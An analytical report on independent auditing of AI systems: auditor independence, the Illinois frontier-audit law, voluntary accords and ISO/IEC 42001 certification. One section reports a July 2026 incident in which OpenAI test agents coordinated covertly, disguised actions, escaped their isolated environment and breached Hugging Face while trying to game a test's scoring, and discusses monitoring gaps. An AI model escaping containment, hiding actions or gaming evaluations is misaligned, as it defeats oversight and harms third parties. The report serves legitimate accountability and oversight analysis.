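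Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms took part, and a plant visit took about a day. But an AI auditor may need months to learn how a company's systems fit together. For complex cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. A regulator could pick a firm at random from those qualified to audit a given kind of system and assign it for, say, three years.

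The effect on pollution may be the hardest part to reproduce, because Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, while an employer in New York can publish a poor impact ratio without breaking the hiring law. More honest audits would still inform job applicants but might not make the filters any fairer.

### What inspecting the auditors has changed

Financial auditing has had the same conflict for much longer. The US energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as audits. Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. In a 2014 study that Raji and colleagues cite, audits were worse when the client had shown interest in buying other services later. But another study found that such sales opportunities had no effect on the quality of expert reports for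 companies facing a takeover.

Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The board decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. Inspection seems to improve audits. One study found that auditors whom the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. But the uninspected auditors mostly had foreign clients, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

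Even with the board in place, companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the Act requires only a change of the partner in charge. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing had turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 financial crisis. The board had existed for several years by then. If they are right, the prospect of inspection did not stop auditors from going easy on clients they wanted to keep.

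Brundage and colleagues still want a similar board for AI, and they are probably right. They propose a non-profit body that sets standards, accredits auditors and can revoke their credentials. The government would approve its standards, and it would pay enough to attract experts. Many of its directors should come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Such a board could run the rechecks and plant the faults described above. If its inspectors check only that the files are complete, auditors will learn to focus on paperwork rather than on finding faults.

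### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it protects independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator assigns the auditor | The company can't shop for a lenient one | Needs enough qualified auditors, and a regulator free of political pressure |
| Pooled fees | The company can't use payment as a reward or threat | If the fee is too low, auditors skimp on the work |
| Rotation | Breaks up comfortable relationships and brings a fresh look | Loses knowledge of the company, which may still pick the next auditor |
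| Ban on consulting for the auditee | Removes a second contract that the auditor might want to protect | The audit fee remains an incentive |
| Cooling-off periods | Keep people from auditing a recent employer or joining a company they have just audited | Exclude scarce experts and miss informal ties |
| Re-audits of a sample | Make a false report risky | Expensive, and hard where conclusions rest on judgement |
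| Liability for false reports | Makes the auditor pay for some of the harm | Fault is hard to prove, and honest auditors may avoid risky systems |

The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed. One analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors seem to get more lenient with familiarity. But a study of rotating audit partners found few benefits, apart from more corrections to past accounts in the first two years, and Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent the false readings. The EU's Digital Services Act combines rotation with a ban on selling related services, and Illinois will have conflict-of-interest rules for auditors of frontier developers, but such rules are weaker while the company being audited still chooses the auditor.

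Where the law requires an audit, a regulator should therefore start by assigning the auditor, fixing its fee and rechecking its work, and use the other remedies to support these measures. In a voluntary audit, the lender could let its insurer or an industry body pick the auditor. It could also sign a three-year, fixed-price contract that it can't cancel because of a bad report. The auditor would then have little to gain from leniency until the contract came up for renewal.

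Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers for frontier audits: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers, or the whole industry through a levy. They do not yet favour any of these because there is little evidence, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Insurers are attractive because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But that incentive extends only to the losses they cover, and an applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses may never make a claim.

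An auditing firm can also limit how much it earns from any one client. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15 per cent. Seven developers would be a large part of the industry, so Brundage and colleagues think the threshold may have to be higher for AI.

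Auditors' liability also needs a limit. An auditor paid $250,000 can't cover $50 million of harm, and a client might sue over an honest negative report that hurt its share price. Auditors who fear such lawsuits may refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, where audits matter most. Courts should be able to hold auditors liable for reports that they knew were false or that no careful auditor would have signed, but the law should protect auditors who followed accepted methods and reached an honest conclusion.

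### Jobs, friendships and future access

Refusing fees doesn't make an auditor fully independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. But evaluators still need developers to give them access to new models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can put quiet pressure on them to soften their findings. Publishing the terms of access helps a little, because readers can see what the company restricted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

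Evaluators may also want to work for the company. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, includes a question about whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this question leaves out people who have just left the developer, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. In a METR assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job at the company, and the answer to the question was still "No". METR evidently disclosed the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures, but the question should have covered them. The scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

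The usual objection to strict rules is that they would exclude most of the people who can do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that developers' employees are well suited to evaluating models. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised safety evaluators had only a few hundred full-time staff. Many experts also own shares in AI companies and can't easily sell them while the companies remain private.

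This argument holds up well for frontier models but poorly for hiring filters, which any competent statistician can test. Even for frontier models, it justifies exceptions only for certain roles. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, while a lead auditor with no direct shares in the company takes responsibility for the whole audit. Having the lead auditor sign the findings would make it harder to use that person as a front for the subcontractor, and such signatures have improved results in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues would also enlarge the pool of auditors by training academics, who have many of the necessary skills.

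The scope of a cooling-off rule matters as much as its length. Suppose 100 specialists left five frontier developers in the past two years, 20 from each. Barring them only from auditing their former employer excludes 20 people from any one audit, while barring them from auditing any frontier developer excludes all 100. The narrower rule is more practical, but someone who left one developer may own shares in it and gain from a harsh report on its rival. Bak-Coleman points to a rule US heart associations use when writing medical guidelines. Panel members with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AI auditors could adopt the same rule.

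Waiting periods don't cover every tie between an auditor and the company it audits. One of the lead outside investigators of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face is married to a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. That timing matters, but readers should still know about the marriage when deciding how far to trust the report.

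### Outsiders without a contract

Journalists, academics and campaign groups that audit a system without the company's permission have no client to please, and they can find problems that official testers miss. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards institute NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition until outside researchers published the Gender Shades audit. It had therefore missed that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

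But a company can refuse these auditors access or threaten them. New York University researchers received a cease-and-desist order over their study of how Facebook delivers advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups that had scrutinised it. A company can also suspend a researcher's account for breaking its terms of service, and testing safeguards often means asking for things that those terms forbid.

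Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop whose participants called for a legal *safe harbour* for outside evaluators, which would protect them from penalties if they met certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose that it cover good-faith testing under published rules. Researchers would have to disclose faults responsibly and could not take or misuse sensitive data. In return, the company could not sue them for the testing or close their accounts. Security researchers already work under similar policies when they report software flaws.

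Developers could promise most of the protections of a safe harbour without waiting for legislation. A promise is weaker than a law, because the company can withdraw it and usually decides who has met the conditions. Even under a law, researchers might have to prove their good faith in court after publication, which a small group may be unable to afford. A quick ruling from an independent body before testing starts would help. A safe harbour also doesn't oblige a company to open its records.

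Legal protection can also go to the wrong party. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen, for example, if lawmakers shielded developers from lawsuits in exchange for being audited. A developer would then have even more reason to seek a lenient auditor, because a shallow audit would give it immunity as well as a good report.

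## Auditing the developers of the most advanced AI

A shallow audit is most dangerous at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. All three arrangements are harder to rely on there because the possible harm is severe, much of the evidence is secret, few outsiders are qualified, and a model may be out of date before the audit report is finished.

Developers also use models internally before customers see them, and some models never reach customers. An audit tied to public release misses the risks of internal use. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

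### Illinois requires a yearly audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

The audit duty applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, if the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Operations used for later fine-tuning count towards the total. Computing power is a convenient threshold but an imperfect measure of danger. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to produce today, and better methods cut that by two-thirds in a year. A company with enough revenue to meet the other condition, but which had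 never trained a model above the computing threshold, could then build a model with that ability without becoming subject to the audit duty.

From 1 January 2028, a covered developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

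The framework must also cover the developer's own use of its models, which partly addresses the problem of unreleased models. The developer must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of the risks from this use, normally every three months.

The yearly audits begin on the same date, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework and transparency requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework.

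| Subject | What the law requires | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety | Who approves auditors |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest of either party in the other; no fee that depends on the result | How long an auditor may serve, or how soon it may hire the developer's former staff |
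| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | Whether the auditor can test the models |
| Report | A conclusion on "substantial" compliance, any material deviations, an assessment of internal controls, the methods used, the staff involved and their conflicts, and the lead auditor's signature | The level of assurance |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the report | When the auditor has to finish |

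The conflict-of-interest rules bar the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the developer chooses the auditor and can drop a strict one after a year. The law has no equivalent of the assigned auditors and random rechecks that reduced false reports in Gujarat.

The developer may forbid auditors to copy or remove material, restrict their notes and make them work on its premises, which is reasonable for trade secrets and dangerous information. The redaction rules are harder to defend. The developer must describe and justify what it removes from the published report, but the law guarantees even the Attorney General only a redacted copy. A regulator who can't read a passage can't tell whether it contains a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The state could safely ask for the full text, because the law already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests.

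A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deeper audit of a frontier system costs $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping the first audit might be no more than the cost of having it done. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known developer more than the fine would.

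A larger weakness is that the law lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets few minimum standards. For example, a developer must describe its thresholds for dangerous abilities but can choose those thresholds itself. Because it can be fined for breaking its promises, it has an incentive to promise little. The large online platforms have a similar incentive when they write the benchmarks for their own audits.

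Illinois would let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state law, but only if the state agency finds the rule substantially equivalent, including on independent audits. A federal rule that relied on self-reporting would not qualify. Congress could still override the state law altogether.

### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, share a core template with the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers have to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Unlike the Illinois law, neither requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The public in those two states therefore mostly has to take the developer's word that it followed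 its published practices. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, puts more weight on outside testing. Signatories are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one they have already assessed, or they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. If the search fails, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

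An exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a developer is less likely to find one if it offers poor access or a tight deadline. The code's evaluators examine the model, whereas the Illinois auditor examines whether the developer follows its procedures, so a company that has met one requirement may still have a lot of work to do to meet the other.

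### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire an outside auditor a year before Illinois requires one. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. This structure is sensible because the board would hear from outsiders as well as the company's own staff.

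The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines in December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day.

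The order is awkward because the companies may have to hire auditors before they have settled the standards to audit against, and the committee may meet before the auditor has anything to report. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

The announced commitments also leave out most of what Illinois wrote into law, including what qualifies a firm as an auditor, how it must handle conflicts of interest, what it may see and who may read the report. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for a narrow review whose report stays private. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that gives customers and regulators no way to enforce it.

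The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Until then, outsiders can judge each company's commitment by whether it publishes the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the terms of access.

### Capabilities, compliance or the whole company

In its December statement, the White House said the auditor would "monitor model safety", which could mean three different kinds of audit. The auditor could test what a model can do. It could check whether the company follows its own safety framework, which Homewood and colleagues call a third-party compliance review. Or it could examine the whole organisation, including its security, unreleased models and management, as auditors would under the AI Assurance Levels.

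A company can easily pass one of these and fail another. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test its model for cyberattack abilities before every public release, and to add extra safeguards if the model solves more than half of the tasks.

| What happened | Capability test by an outsider | Compliance review | Audit of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff gave the model one hour per task, and it solved 40 per cent. With a day per task it solves 70 per cent | Fails | Passes | Fails |
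| Staff skipped the test, but the model solves almost nothing even with a day per task | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Staff tested the released model properly and found it harmless. A stronger unreleased model can reach the company's entire network | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Skipping the test is a compliance failure that matters even though the model is harmless, because staff who skip one test may skip the next. The compliance reviewer has no grounds to object to the unreleased model, because the framework covers only public releases.

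The audit of the whole company gives all three a failing result, but only if the auditor has time to examine everything. With the same budget, a broader audit examines each part less thoroughly and could miss the one-hour time limit. Illinois chose a compliance review and reduced the review's main weakness by requiring frameworks to cover internal use and auditors to assess internal controls. A developer with a model close to a dangerous threshold should still pay for separate capability tests.

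Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to give outsiders some assurance. They also acknowledge that reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation. The risk to reputation is part of the reason for publishing a review.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The best public example of outsiders examining a frontier developer's internal use of its models followed a serious failure at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Agents escaped, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July.

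Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it did not find evidence of its own agents' involvement until 20 July, after another security alert. It then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what had happened. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

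Strictly speaking, this was an investigation and not an audit, because the outsiders had questions to answer instead of criteria to check against. But like an audit, it depended on independence, access and competence.

**Access.** According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice. On the first two visits, they had about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one. They ended up with about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

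The investigators could ask for more data but not search OpenAI's systems for it. They also couldn't question the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had blocked even its own researchers from accessing that model.

To find out how much was missing from their records, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any auditor who depends on the auditee for records could do a similar check by picking something the records should explain and seeing whether they do.

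About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so they could pass tasks they couldn't solve honestly. About 7 per cent of the records contained actions that agents had disguised. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

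OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the dates to be covered. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably most want answers to the excluded questions.

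The amount of material was also a problem. Many of the 1,300 records ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. Even if each record had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read it. Reading all the records would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

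Those agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the other model involved in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an action was plainly deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysing agents had lied but was not confident it would have noticed. A model from another developer would also have made errors, but it would have been less likely to share the habits of the models involved in the attack.

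**Independence.** METR received free computing but took no fee. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though not the general terms of the engagement. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

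*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* contains findings that embarrassed OpenAI and describes its own limits in unusual detail, so a commenter on its LessWrong version went too far in arguing that a report made on these terms "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the investigators were much more independent in answering the questions than in choosing them. The report is good evidence of what the agents did and almost no evidence of whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

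### Which earlier checks might have caught it

OpenAI's account shows that the company had several warnings before the attack:

- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw such messages and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.
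- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the known holes and resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents found another way to communicate and began to reach the internet.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Staff repaired the service, but the more dangerous fault, the agents' behaviour, continued.

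An expert control of the test itself might have helped. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. A specialist could have looked for impossible tasks beforehand and removed them, or at least stopped agents that had made no honest progress. This would have removed much of the motive for cheating, but agents would still have been able to escape.

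Internal auditors could have checked whether staff on call had clear rules for stopping a test. A rule to stop whenever agents get round their isolation would have ended this test on 27 June, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. The auditors would have had to check for such a rule in advance, since even a rapid internal review usually takes longer than two weeks.

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now runs on models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but such a claim is easy to make about an incident the company has already studied. An outside auditor could test it by staging a different escape without warning the security team and timing the response.

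A yearly third-party audit would probably have missed the problem. The breach on 11 July came 46 days after the internal team's observation on 26 May. An auditor visiting on a random day of the year would have had about a one-in-eight chance of arriving in that period, and would still have had to hear about the notes. An auditor who came in March might have found weak rules for handling incidents, but not the incident.

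The Illinois law may not require developers to report a similar breach. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer's lawyers could argue that agents trying to fool an automated scorer don't meet that description. The state should lower the threshold so that developers must report any unauthorised intrusion by their models into someone else's systems.

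METR had called for something similar before its own investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. Such a log would have put the observations from May and June in one place, where an internal or outside auditor could have seen that they were connected.

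### Should outside audits be compulsory?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, holds that outside assessment complements a developer's internal work but can't replace it. The July incident supports this. Only people inside OpenAI could have stopped the test within hours, and no outsider would have understood the systems well enough to rebuild them. But the same people had the alert in June and let the test continue. Although outside assessment does complement internal work, that is a poor argument for leaving it to the developer's discretion.

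Supporters of compulsory audits can point out that METR's work depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI shared data generously, and METR praised it for that, but another company might refuse access after seeing the headlines. Under the Illinois law, a developer can't avoid the audit by declining to cooperate, and it can't keep the whole report private if the result is bad.

A yearly audit is still the wrong tool for an incident like this one. A reader of the investigation suggested that the law require developers to admit outside investigators once an incident passes a set level of severity, and to give them access like that of the US board that investigates air crashes. This would be a better addition to the Illinois law than more frequent audits. The investigators, not the company, would then decide which dates and questions to cover.

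The Center for Democracy and Technology's condition that assessment should protect the public, and not merely the company, is a useful test for any such law. The Illinois act meets this test in one important respect. Its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer with a favourable audit can still be sued over harm it causes. But an injured person can't sue for a breach of the act itself.

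The most serious doubt is whether auditors can keep up. Three capable people studying about a week of activity could read only a small part of the 1,300 records they had. Next year's systems will probably produce more. Another reader of the investigation pointed out that people now depend heavily on AI to investigate AI, and asked what happens if the investigating model is untrustworthy.

This objection is strong against audits meant to establish what every agent did, but weaker against audits of a developer's controls. A person can still find out in a few days of interviews and drills whether a night-shift engineer may stop a test and whether the alert reaches someone senior, and the answers stay useful after the next model arrives.

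Where auditors have to rely on AI to read the records, they should measure how reliable it is. They could insert invented episodes of misconduct into a copy of the records and count how many the AI reports. If it finds only 12 of 20, the auditors can say in their report that its failure to find misconduct in the real records is weak evidence that there was none.

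## Which audits a trustworthy-AI framework should accept

When an auditor admits that a search could have missed misconduct, someone still has to decide what the report can be relied on for. That person may be a regulator, a hospital manager buying a triage model, or someone writing a trustworthy-AI framework, which is a published set of principles for judging whether an AI system deserves trust. The best-known frameworks contain plenty of guidance on what to examine but very little on when to accept the result.

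### What existing frameworks leave open

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, contain seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability, which covers auditability. In the passage that Verma and colleagues quote, the group writes that auditability "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes", especially in critical applications. The group wanted independent audits to be possible for systems that affect fundamental rights or safety.

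But a company can make an audit possible by keeping perfect records without ever being audited. The guidelines don't specify who should audit, how often, or what result is good enough. AI HLEG's follow-up, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), doesn't either, because it is a checklist for self-evaluation.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) has a similar list of qualities and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The accompanying playbook, according to a copy on myctrl.tools, recommends regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" by independent assessors. The developer of a medical model can therefore follow the playbook by having colleagues from another department assess the model. NIST kept the wording flexible deliberately because it wrote for every kind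 of organisation, but a hospital can't infer from "we follow the NIST framework" that any outsider has seen the model.

NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, wants federal agencies to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems "as needed" (*Recommendations*, 2024). It says an audit should establish, among other things, whether the system is fit for its actual use, whether the developer has reduced the risks sufficiently, whether the data are of adequate quality, and whether someone outside the development team with enough power reviews the system. These are good questions, but two competent auditors could disagree about what counts as "sufficient" or "adequate" for the same triage model. NTIA partly anticipated this, since it wants auditors who lack agreed standards to show their work so that others can evaluate it.

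### Eight conditions

A favourable report is useful only if a bad system would have had trouble getting it. Suppose an employer thinks that 70 per cent of the hiring filters on the market are sound, and that 95 per cent of the sound ones would pass a certain audit. If 30 per cent of the unsound ones would pass too, then the chance that a filter with a pass is sound is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.88

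If 80 per cent of the unsound systems would pass, the result is only about 0.73, and the employer has learned almost nothing from the audit. Each of the first seven conditions below blocks a way for a bad system to get a good report. The last deals with faults the auditor found.

| Condition | Reason for it | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | Otherwise the auditor can settle on a standard the system happens to meet | Words such as "fair" or "responsible" with no measure or pass mark |
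| A scope that matches the system in use | Findings about another version or setting may not apply | No version number, settings or list of exclusions |
| Sufficient access | Nobody can report a fault in material they never saw | "We reviewed information provided by management", and nothing more specific |
| Disclosed conflicts | Readers need to know who could have rewarded a lenient result | No mention of who chose and paid the auditor |
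| Demonstrated competence | An auditor who can't recognise a fault will report none | A firm's logo, but no names, qualifications or past work |
| Reported limits | Readers tend to take silence for a clean result | Many strengths, and not one thing the auditor couldn't test |
| An expiry condition | The system may change the week after the audit | A date of issue and nothing else |
| Follow-up of findings | A fault in a report still harms people until someone repairs it | Recommendations without an owner, a deadline or a retest |

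The reader should reject outright a report without criteria or a clear scope, because they can't tell what its conclusion is about. The other gaps may only mean that the auditor forgot to record something, so the reader should ask the auditor before rejecting the report. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the reader can sometimes still accept the report for a narrower purpose.

Accountants use ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results, which requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that AI auditors should use this standard instead of inventing their own rules. The criterion "The lender's model is fair" does not meet these requirements. "Women's approval rate was at least 0.8 times men's among last year's applicants" is understandable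 and probably reliable, but it is incomplete if the lender's promise also covered ethnicity. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can normally presume that criteria from a recognised body are suitable, but not criteria that someone wrote for a single audit. Most AI audits still use criteria written for a single audit, so the audit report should explain why they are suitable.

In a report with reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as that the lender met the criterion. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest the lender failed to meet it. This is a weaker conclusion, particularly if the auditor did little checking, but a hurried buyer can easily read the two as the same.

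A framework could borrow a rule on access from the certification of AI management. Before the audit, the certification body has to ask what material the client will withhold, such as source code or raw data. If the body can't audit adequately without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. This is better than discovering halfway through that access is inadequate, when both sides have spent money and want a result.

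Most of these conditions apply equally to internal audits and expert controls. The condition on conflicts of interest needs adapting for internal audits, because disclosing that an internal auditor works for the company adds little. The report should instead state whether the auditors helped to build the system, who sets their pay and who received their findings. Specialists examining a new kind of system may have to work out their criteria as they go, which is acceptable if they record which criteria they chose after seeing results.

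### Who certifies the auditor

Competence is the hardest condition for a reader to check, so a three-level certification system has developed to help establish it. A company sets up an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and controls it uses to govern its AI. A certification body audits that system against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial.

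The accreditation body judges the certifier against two further standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. ISO (2025) published the latter in July 2025. India's accreditation board reproduces many of the clauses in a checklist for applicants, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor needs:

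- education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time IT or data-protection work, and a year or more involving AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years.

The certifier can't advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and it can't carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It can't outsource the certification audit either.

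These rules are strict about conflicts of interest but require little AI experience. One year is enough to learn how a company should govern a model, but hardly enough to judge whether a triage model misses too many strokes. For up to two years after the year of publication, team leaders can also count experience of information-security audits in place of AI audits. Readers who need technical findings should therefore ask who did the testing rather than rely on the certificate alone.

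Accreditation is also recent. UKAS, the British accreditation body, had seven certifiers in the first group of its pilot and 12 more applying. BSI, the British standards and certification company, was the first certifier UKAS accredited for this work, according to BSI's announcement on 17 November 2025, which also reported a Dutch accreditation (BSI, 2025). An American accreditation followed in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). The pilot has now ended and applications remain open, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. A certificate from an unaccredited body can look just as official, so a buyer should check that the certifier is on the accreditation body's list.

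### Why the certificate doesn't show that a model is safe

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about how an organisation manages AI, not about how well a particular model performs. Suppose the vendor of a triage model has a procedure that requires a clinical test and a manager's decision on the result. The vendor runs the test, finds that the model misses 12 per cent of urgent patients, records the figure and accepts the risk. An auditor of the management system could find that the vendor followed every step. The certificate would not show the miss rate, even though a hospital might find it unacceptable.

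The rules for certifiers likewise require the certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The client can't put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests product conformity. The rules also state that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

Scope and timing weaken the link further. The certificate may cover only part of a company's business, and it refers to a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls the company applies. The certifier must visit at least once a calendar year and renew the certificate every three years. Between visits, the company has to report major changes to its management system, but retraining a model does not necessarily count as one.

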